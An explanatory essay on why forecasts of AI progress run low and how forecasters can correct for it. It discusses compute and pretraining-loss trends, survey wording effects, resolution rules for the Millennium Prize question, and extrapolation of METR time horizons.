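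Gains from extra computation might not last if they depend on spending ever more per problem. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent progress has another source. A reader of the post suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than their time horizon, the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. If the cost doubles more slowly, AI is getting cheaper for each hour of human work it can do, and the gains could continue.

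### Inputs that grow together

Companies have also been adding more of everything that goes into a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives these growth rates:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |

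The first three figures fit together, because 3.5 times the money buying 1.49 times the performance per dollar gives about 5.2 times the computation.

Better algorithms also get more out of each unit of computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is equivalent to having 2.8 times more computation each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists two other estimates of three and four times a year. These estimates are similar, but the first is very uncertain. Its 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to a yearly gain of between 64 and 1.5 times.

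Multiplying fivefold annual growth in computation by a threefold annual gain from algorithms gives about 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, the amount of computation the old algorithms would have needed to get the same results. Over three years, effective compute grows about 3,400-fold, but a forecaster who counts only computation would expect 125-fold growth.

Better data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, which is less than the other estimates.

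But their models were tiny, and some methods help mainly at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves about 10% in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Patel and Han also think the newer methods were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible.

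Growth in computation can explain why progress was fast, but does not easily explain why it sped up in late 2024. Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for training computation since 2020, and growth in chip sales has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023. A change in how companies used their computation is a more likely cause, since reasoning models appeared around the time progress sped up.

### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

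Pretraining had its own break in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, take the probability the model had given it, then average the negative logarithms:

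loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the loss values, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%. The model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or 47%.

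Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures on behalf of METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased model. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

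The sevenfold figure is so large partly because loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, loss fell by 0.08, more than the earlier trend line falls in three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from reinforcement learning and other later training.

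gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. On this view some of the fall is delayed progress, and a longer average is a better guide to the future. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 in 2026, the average fall was between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier trend. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but it seems at least as plausible as a permanent sevenfold acceleration.

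The measurements have problems too. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the graph's shape is an artefact. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the loss per token would rise even if the model were no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the graph makes progress around 2024 look slower than it was. This change would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

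Pretraining loss departed from its trend, but two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and another index, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of December 5 about this difference. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, but says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. For now, the faster improvement in pretraining loss is not good evidence that AI's general abilities sped up again in 2026.

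### Why loss did not predict particular skills

Companies had been able to forecast loss for years. Researchers found around 2020 that it follows a scaling law, a smooth curve that a company can fit to small training runs and extend to large ones:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the avoidable loss. But loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens, such as common words and closing brackets, have little to do with hard reasoning. A small fall in the average could mean that the model has become slightly better at everything or much better at something rare.

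In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as arithmetic, that smaller models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness often came from all-or-nothing marking. If a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting a five-digit answer entirely right rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so gradual improvement looks like a leap.

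Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of these cases, but their argument helps forecasters only when someone has measured the gradual improvement. People who use a proof or a program need the whole thing to work. Willison (2026) similarly wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that made many much harder coding problems possible.

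Prediction has improved somewhat since then. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. Researchers can also fit curves directly to benchmark scores if existing models already get some of the questions right. They could not do this for the proof of a famous conjecture, because every model scored zero until one succeeded.

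Nobody has shown that they can predict which skill will appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted this for OpenAI's graph. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace since February, the loss would take a little over five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69. A forecaster could use that pace to estimate when such a model might exist, but not what it could do.

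### AI in AI research

Progress may also have sped up because AI now helps to build AI. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in merged code, and Thomas Kwa of METR argues from this that coding agents plausibly make the company's researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate depends on standard economic assumptions, and writing code is only part of research, which also involves deciding which experiments are worth running.

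*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured that second skill with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code, so that the model's own coding ability did not matter. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one graphics chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard for comparison.

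A model's multiplier is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

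Models are reaching good results much sooner, but their final scores are improving no faster than before. Relative to the expert's score, they doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback, so progress may be slower in research where an experiment takes months.

The timing makes it unlikely that AI's choice of experiments caused the break in pretraining loss. If the multiplier doubled every three months up to Opus 5.5, which dates from September 2026, it was about 0.5 in February. The leading models then needed about twice as much chip time as the best experts. AI may still have helped by writing code. If the multiplier keeps growing, most of its effect would come after 2026.

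Forecasts of that effect vary widely. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They offer this result as an illustration, and it assumes that eight problems with quick feedback represent AI research in general.

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on whether automated research would speed up AI progress. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

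A threefold acceleration requires far more than three times the usual growth in effective compute. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, tripling the pace means growth of 15³, or about 3,400-fold, a year. Physical computation grows only about fivefold a year, so algorithms and training methods would have to supply nearly all the rest. Both groups thought better methods applied after pretraining were the most likely source of an acceleration.

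METR also asked participants for forecasts that assumed AI had reached certain milestones. Assuming AI could outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median forecast to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in one year, the median superforecaster gave a probability below 0.5%, while the median expert gave one above 18%.

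The survey had only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so it is a poor guide to what experts in general think. METR calls the results suggestive.

### Hard-to-check work and limits on growth

Code and mathematics may be exceptions. A program can't tell whether a research plan is wise or an essay is persuasive, so companies have no easy way to reward models for such work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5's choices matched the researchers' 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With only 92 pairs, chance could move the model's score by several points, but it would still be clearly below the human figure.

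*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models found the right broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test is somewhat unfair because a good idea that nobody published counts as a miss. Still, the contrast with *TasteVal* suggests that models are good at learning from one experiment what to try next, but much weaker at judging in advance which research is worth doing.

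Skills learned on problems with checkable answers may partly carry over to other work. In Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement, which suggests that the transfer is limited so far.

Growth in inputs may also slow. Reinforcement learning initially used little computing power, so companies could scale it up much faster than pretraining. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much computing power as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as companies' total supply, and some of the recent acceleration will prove to have been a one-time gain.

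Raffel stresses in *When will language models be good enough?* that scaling needs exponentially growing investment. Raffel estimates that training costs grow about fivefold a year and that OpenAI spends roughly $10 billion on training. Epoch AI currently estimates 3.5-fold growth, but even at that rate $10 billion becomes about $430 billion after three years. Training computation is also growing twice as fast as the computing power of new chips, so the largest training runs use a growing share of the world's supply, which can't continue for long. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the main trends to last through 2030.

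Data could also run short. If pretraining has improved mainly through better data, as Patel and Han found at small scale, progress will depend on whether text written by AI can replace the human text that companies have already used. Patel and Han did not test this but have no particular reason to think it will fail. They also report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much past work on data was trying different selections and measuring the results. AI researchers could automate that kind of work, so data might improve faster even as new human text becomes scarce.

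## How question wording and base rates shape the answer

The question, rather than the forecaster, can make predicted AI progress look slow. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 with almost the same questions each time. Changes in wording that should not have mattered shifted the dates researchers predicted by decades.

For the latest published edition of its survey, in October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered each $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The 2016 edition had 352 respondents and the 2022 edition 738. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, notes one small bias towards later dates, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates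 were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI about 11 years sooner than the others.

### Every task and every occupation

In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. It told them to consider what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt. The table shows the year by which the combined answers reached a 50% chance.

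| Edition | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date forecast for all tasks. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents can't explain the gap.

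The order of the questions may explain part of it. Before asking when all occupations would be automated, AI Impacts asked about truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, and then asked people to name a job that would be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations. The jobs people named most often were in computing and mathematics, the fields where AI has since improved fastest.

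A third approach supports the earlier date. Researchers estimated how far their own field had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. If each field continued at the same rate, the median field would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years researchers gave for every task than to the 93 they gave for every occupation. Most of them said progress had sped up during their careers, so 19 years is probably too long.

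*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that people quote the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. Its own analysis merges the two and gives a 50% chance by 2073. This stops people from picking whichever date suits them, but a date between two contradictory answers is not obviously better than either. Adamczewski prefers quoting a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

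### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also asked about every milestone in two ways. Half the researchers named the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed periods, such as the next 10 or 20 years. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023:

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance that machines can do every task | 20 years |
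| Chance of this within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance of this within 40 years | 50% |
| Years until a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 70 years |
| Chance of this within 50 years | 10% |

Researchers who were asked to name the year when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task gave 2043, while the answers of those who were asked for probabilities by fixed dates pointed to 2063. Asking for a year may suggest that the event is coming, whereas asking about a fixed date makes it easy to answer "probably not by then". Wording matters most when people have no settled opinion, and Alexander suggests in *Through a Glass Darkly* that most of the researchers made one up on the spot.

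Levermore (2023) checked ten milestones from the 2016 edition. Asking for the probability by a set date, rather than the date for a set probability, gave a later forecast for five of them, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. For example, researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance that AI could write a Top 40 song gave a median of ten years, but those asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 27.5%.

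Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. In a survey cited by Grace and colleagues, the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of rare events.

This makes it risky to compare surveys. If one survey asks for the chance that something will happen by 2030 and another asks for the year it will happen, answers to the first will tend to look more sceptical, even if the same people answer both.

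### Milestones in code and mathematics

The AI Impacts surveys also cover specific tasks. Alexander lists the median dates from the first two editions:

| Milestone | 2016 edition | 2022 edition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing simple, readable Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2051 | 2027 | Almost certainly met |
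| Routinely and autonomously proving theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2037 | Arguably met |

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait fell by about two and a half years for Python and three years for the Putnam, and stayed the same for publishable theorems. Neither drop was statistically significant.

A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it in less than a year. AI solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, so it could almost certainly match the best Putnam entrants. The theorem milestone is less clear because AI must also work by itself and choose what to prove. OpenAI's 377 results in October 2026 look routine enough, but it is debatable how autonomously the AI worked.

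In 2023 AI Impacts added a harder task to its survey: solving one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones without further human input. The researchers surveyed expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could do this. OpenAI gave its agents almost exactly this task in September 2026, although its mathematicians directed them. The researchers also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that handles payments from scratch. This has probably happened, since AI can now finish software tasks that take a person about a working week.

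The 2016 forecasts looked good at first. Levermore scored them in early 2023 and judged that 10 of 32 milestones had happened, compared with about nine expected. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 would have made the score worse. AI had progressed faster than expected in coding and text, and more slowly in games and robotics.

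The 2022 forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had been reached before their median forecast dates within about a year. None had come later, but none could have, because the earliest median date was 2024 and Alexander was counting in 2023. Still, eight of the nine came before the date by which researchers had given them even a 10% chance of being reached.

Some of the milestones had already been met before the survey. The median researcher in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code in 2025, four years after it first did so. AI Impacts had kept old milestones on the list for consistency, and respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood the question. However, ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and, in the opinion of Alexander's judges, met five more milestones that researchers had put between four and ten years away.

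Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, such as five years for something fairly hard, whatever the current year is. If researchers had done only this, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas sticking to their earlier dates would have meant no change. The median change was three years later. A habit like this can make forecasts accurate in one survey and too slow in the next.

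There are no published survey results from 2025 or 2026 to show whether researchers' expectations have caught up with AI progress. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results of a 2024 edition were coming soon, but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. The newest comparable answers therefore date from about a year before the first reasoning models. Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says they changed many of the questions.

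### The Clay Institute's rules

With LEAP's question on the Millennium Prize Problems, the difficulty is in the resolution criteria. Panelists gave the chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. "Substantially help" means that five specialists would call AI's part "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The Clay Mathematics Institute decides whether a problem is solved, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists its three conditions:

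- A qualifying outlet has published the solution.
- At least two years have passed since then.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

The Clay Institute can take much longer than two years to recognise a solution. It took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven problems it has recognised as solved.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came too late to count by 2027, so even someone who knew in 2025 exactly when it would come should have answered 0% for that year. A forecaster who answered 2% will get a Brier penalty of 0.0004. One who expected a proof in 2026, and so answered 50%, will get 0.25 despite being right about AI.

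For 2030, the probability is roughly a product of two others:

P(counts by end of 2030) ≈ P(published by end of 2028) × P(recognised in time, if published)

Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance to a proof being published by the end of 2028, and a one-in-three chance to the Clay Institute then acting in time. Another gives a proof only a 20% chance but expects no delay. Both answer 20%, which was about the median among LEAP's experts. The first expects AI to progress much faster, but only the forecasters' written reasons would show this difference.

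The forecasts for 2040 are more informative because a few years of delay matter much less by then. The median expert still gave only a 60% chance. The rules can fully explain a low figure for 2027 and partly explain one for 2030, but many experts also doubted that AI would be capable of it.

### How Dan Mayland reached 40%

In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecaster Dan Mayland said he approached this question by starting with the rules, which allowed him to put 2027 at 2%.

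Mayland then looked for a base rate, or how often such events have happened in the past. The Clay Institute announced the prizes in 2000 and one problem has since been solved, which suggests one solution every 25 years. He rejected this figure because the problems are older than the prizes. The Navier–Stokes equations date from 1822 and P versus NP from 1971. He estimated that the problems had been around for about a century on average, and that one had been solved in that time.

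AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks helped him less. The hardest FrontierMath questions seemed closer to the prize problems than Olympiad questions did, but the prize problems need deep thought over very long periods. He also tried not to assume that whatever is hard for people must be hard for AI.

The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was Demis Hassabis's remark that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from a solution. Mayland had to judge whether this was hype, and he described this part of a forecaster's job as being "a bullshit filter".

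Finally, he did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. He might have overestimated how hard the problems are for AI, or believed too much hype about progress. He thought the first was more likely, since Google DeepMind was already using its AI on mathematics and the AI would not get worse. He settled on 40% for 2030, about twice the median forecast of either the experts or the superforecasters. For 2040 he gave 80%, partly because he expected very powerful AI by then.

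Mayland was surprised that others had not given Hassabis's remark more weight. He suggested that some had never seen it and that the Clay Institute's rules may have put others off.

### What the base rate was worth

Mayland did not publish any arithmetic, but it is possible to work out how much other evidence his forecast required. With odds written as p/(1−p), the rule for updating on evidence is:

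new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the event is coming ÷ how likely it is if not)

The table ignores the two-year wait and shows how large the bracket has to be.

| Base rate | Chance over five years | Bracket needed for 20% | Bracket needed for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution in 100 years | 5% | 5 | 13 |
| One solution in 25 years | 18% | 1.1 | 3 |

If Mayland started from a base rate of one solution per century, he must have treated Hassabis's remark and other AI news as very strong evidence. A forecaster who started from one per 25 years could reach the panel's 20% with almost no evidence about AI.

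The higher base rate is probably better, even though it depends on a single solution. The Clay Institute chose only problems that were still unsolved in 2000, which excluded famous problems solved earlier, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Counting the decades before 2000 therefore makes solutions look rarer than they are.

A base rate is useful only while whatever produced the past events stays much the same. The Clay Institute's rules have not changed, so its past slowness is a reasonable guide to how slowly it will act in the future. But the pace at which mathematicians solved problems before 2025 is a poor guide to what 10,000 AI agents can do in four days. Forecasters answering this question therefore needed to rely on history when predicting the institute's behavior and largely ignore it when predicting progress on the mathematics.

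This is easy to see in hindsight. In 2025 the case for a new cause was weaker, since AI had reached gold-medal level on Olympiad problems but had not solved a famous open problem. Many supposed breakthroughs come to nothing, so a forecaster who drops the base rate for each one will usually be wrong. The better signal is whether the new cause has already produced smaller results of the same kind. By that standard, forecasters should have abandoned the historical rate after the unit distance result in May 2026.

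When a technology is already spreading, its past growth rate can be a better starting point for a forecast than its past level. Self-driving cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that this share would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. A forecast that the share would stay at 0.27% would have ignored the growth clearly under way.

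Claims by insiders need similar care. If Hassabis would have made the same remark whether or not a solution was close, the bracket is 1 and forecasters should ignore it. But he was describing a specific problem and his own company's work, which he knew far more about than the panelists did, so his remark deserves more weight than a general prediction that AI will soon outthink everyone. Still, one nearly correct date doesn't show how far to trust such claims.

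### A share of votes reported as a chance

LEAP's three scenarios for 2030 led to a dispute about what its panelists had forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. But it first announced the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress.

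Critics on an online forum pointed out in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Likewise, a panelist who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that share.

The two numbers can differ a lot. Suppose a panelist sees only a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 80% of the panel will recognise it as rapid. If it doesn't, 20% will call it rapid anyway, because people disagree about how impressive AI is. The expected share is then:

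0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

That is more than twice the panelist's actual probability. The answer can also be too low. A panelist who sees a 40% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 60% chance that nobody will might answer 0%, because that result is more likely. The probability experts gave to rapid progress could therefore be higher or lower than 23%.

One of the report's authors defended the design, arguing that it is hard to reward people for accuracy when nobody can say objectively which scenario came true, and that a later vote by the panel provides an answer to score against. This is a fair reason for the design, but the answers still aren't probabilities. The author also agreed that the announcement should have said "best matching", since a panelist could choose a scenario without expecting every detail of it.

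By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal, who had helped persuade the Institute to make the corrections, published a full explanation of the error that month. The original wording had already spread, and in December Wladawsky-Berger (2025) was still describing the 23% as a chance.

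The correction left the meaning of the scenarios unclear. Some critics thought that even the "slow" one came close to human-level AI, while the author reported that some people believed AI had already reached it. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists when they expected a rapid scenario to arrive. Asking for a date avoids confusing votes with probabilities, but two people who give the same year may still be imagining very different AI.

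## How forecasters can correct for underestimation

Forecasters can correct for several causes of underestimation with a simple routine. They start from the latest figure, choose a scale on which the trend is a straight line, extend the line, allow for a change of pace and combine the result with other forecasts. Afterwards they score the forecast and revise. The routine doesn't assume that AI will beat expectations, so it can lower a forecast as well as raise it.

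LEAP's question about the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 is a good test because the answer is almost known. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, but GPT-6 Astra probably reaches about 7 to 10 hours.

### The starting figure

The record stood at 1.5 hours on April 20, when the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey, and at 3.1 hours by May 8. To extend either figure to December 31, a forecaster needs only a doubling time:

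forecast = latest figure × 2^(months left ÷ doubling time)

METR's original trend doubled every seven months, and its estimate for models released since 2023 is a little over four.

| Starting figure | Months left | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours on April 20 | 8.4 | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours on May 8 | 7.8 | 6.7 hours | 12 hours |

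The 3.4 hours in the first row matches the experts' median, but this does not show how they reasoned. Someone who guessed that the record would slightly more than double, or who expected a faster trend to slow down, would have given the same answer.

Using the May figure instead of the April one raises the forecast slightly more than switching to the faster pace does. Either change alone brings the forecast close to the likely result. Making both changes raises it to 12 hours. That looks too high so far, although METR may still publish a higher figure this year.

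New records call for caution partly because each is the highest of many uncertain estimates, so chance is more likely to have pushed it up than down. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its larger task set made the estimates more precise, but the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times. A forecaster can reduce this problem by starting from a line through the last few record-holders instead of the newest one alone.

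The starting figure and the growth rate should also come from the same version of the test. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, changing the tasks raised Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model itself was unchanged. That difference equals about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

METR warns that it may measure a model some time after its release or skip it entirely. A constant delay has little effect on a forecast, because the starting figure was equally late. But if METR skips the year's strongest model, a forecast of its published results can be wrong even if the forecaster predicted AI progress correctly.

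### Extending the trend

The formula draws a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which was more accurate than a straight line in hours would have been. If the record had doubled from 45 minutes to 1.5 hours over the previous seven months, adding hours at the same rate would give only 2.4 hours by the end of December. For percentage scores, the right scale for the straight line is log-odds.

This sort of extrapolation is hard to beat, and even the combined forecasts of the XPT's participants did not clearly outperform it. Forecasters can make it less accurate by assuming too much acceleration. *tdko's Shortform* compares the accelerating curve published with AI 2027, which put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, with the 25 minutes measured for GPT-5 that August. Reaching four hours would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. The curve has since been corrected.

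### Allowing for a change of pace

In April nobody could be sure whether the horizon would double every seven months or every four. A forecaster who picks one rate throws away the evidence for the other. Mixing them keeps both:

P(record above x) = w · P(above x at the fast rate) + (1 − w) · P(above x at the slow rate)

Here w is the chance that the fast rate is correct. Each rate also needs some spread, because results don't land exactly on a trend line. The table starts from 1.5 hours and assumes that about two-thirds of results would fall within a factor of 1.4 of the forecast (a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling).

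| Chance of the fast rate | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4 hours | 5.4 hours | 0.7% |
| 25% | 3.9 hours | 7.3 hours | 7% |
| 50% | 4.7 hours | 8.6 hours | 13% |
| 75% | 5.7 hours | 9.4 hours | 20% |
| 100% | 6.4 hours | 10.0 hours | 26% |

Giving the fast rate a 25% chance raises the median by only half an hour, but it raises the 90th percentile by nearly two hours and makes a result above eight hours ten times as likely. A survey that publishes only medians would therefore leave out most of the difference between forecasters who had considered an acceleration and those who had not. If the forecast uses the May starting figure and gives each rate a 50% chance, the median is about nine hours, which is within the likely range for GPT-6 Astra.

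The same method can allow for a slowdown. Doubling the April figure every 12 months gives 2.4 hours. If a forecaster thinks a slowdown and a speed-up are equally likely, including both widens the range but hardly moves the median.

Choosing the weights takes judgement, but forecasters had evidence to guide them. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that METR's original report had already mentioned that time horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points. That was too little data to justify abandoning the longer trend, but enough to give the faster one perhaps a 25% chance. By the time LEAP asked its question, METR had re-estimated the pace with more tasks, and a chance of 50% or more for the faster trend would have been reasonable.

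Cotra's January forecast for the 50% horizon offers a second test. Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and forecast 24. A four-month doubling time starting from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 gives about 47 hours, and a mixture that weights the two rates equally has a median of about 29. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 40. The mixture would have come closer than the old trend or Cotra's forecast, though the fast rate alone would have come closer still. In early 2025, however, the same mixture would have protected a forecaster against expecting too much.

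Sometimes a trend breaks almost at once. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns tasks that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that the time horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly all their tasks, but even the low end of their full range, 8 minutes, exceeds the 2028 prediction. A mixture that included a growth rate twice as fast would probably have missed this too. The forecast should have included some probability of a sudden jump as well as of faster growth.

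### Combining forecasts

Averaging forecasts helps because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but it doesn't correct mistakes that forecasters share. The median forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 3.5 hours, so combining them could not have produced a forecast close to the result. If everyone in a group has seen the same outdated starting figure, a forecaster learns more from one person who has seen the new figure than from many more who have not.

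A combined forecast should also include the disagreement among experts, which accounts for about half the variation in the expert forecasts that Murphy and colleagues collected. If variation here means variance, a range that covers both this disagreement and each expert's own uncertainty is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's range. Someone who averages the experts' medians but uses one expert's range will be overconfident.

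Adding forecasters to an average does not always improve it, so it seems best to choose them by their record first, provided the record is long enough to show skill. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

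### Scoring and changing the weights

Once the result is known, a forecaster can update the weight given to each rate for the next forecast. Suppose the record at the end of 2026 is eight hours. With the spread used in the table, that result is about 16 times as likely at the fast rate as at the slow one. A forecaster who had given the two rates equal weight should now give the fast rate 94%.

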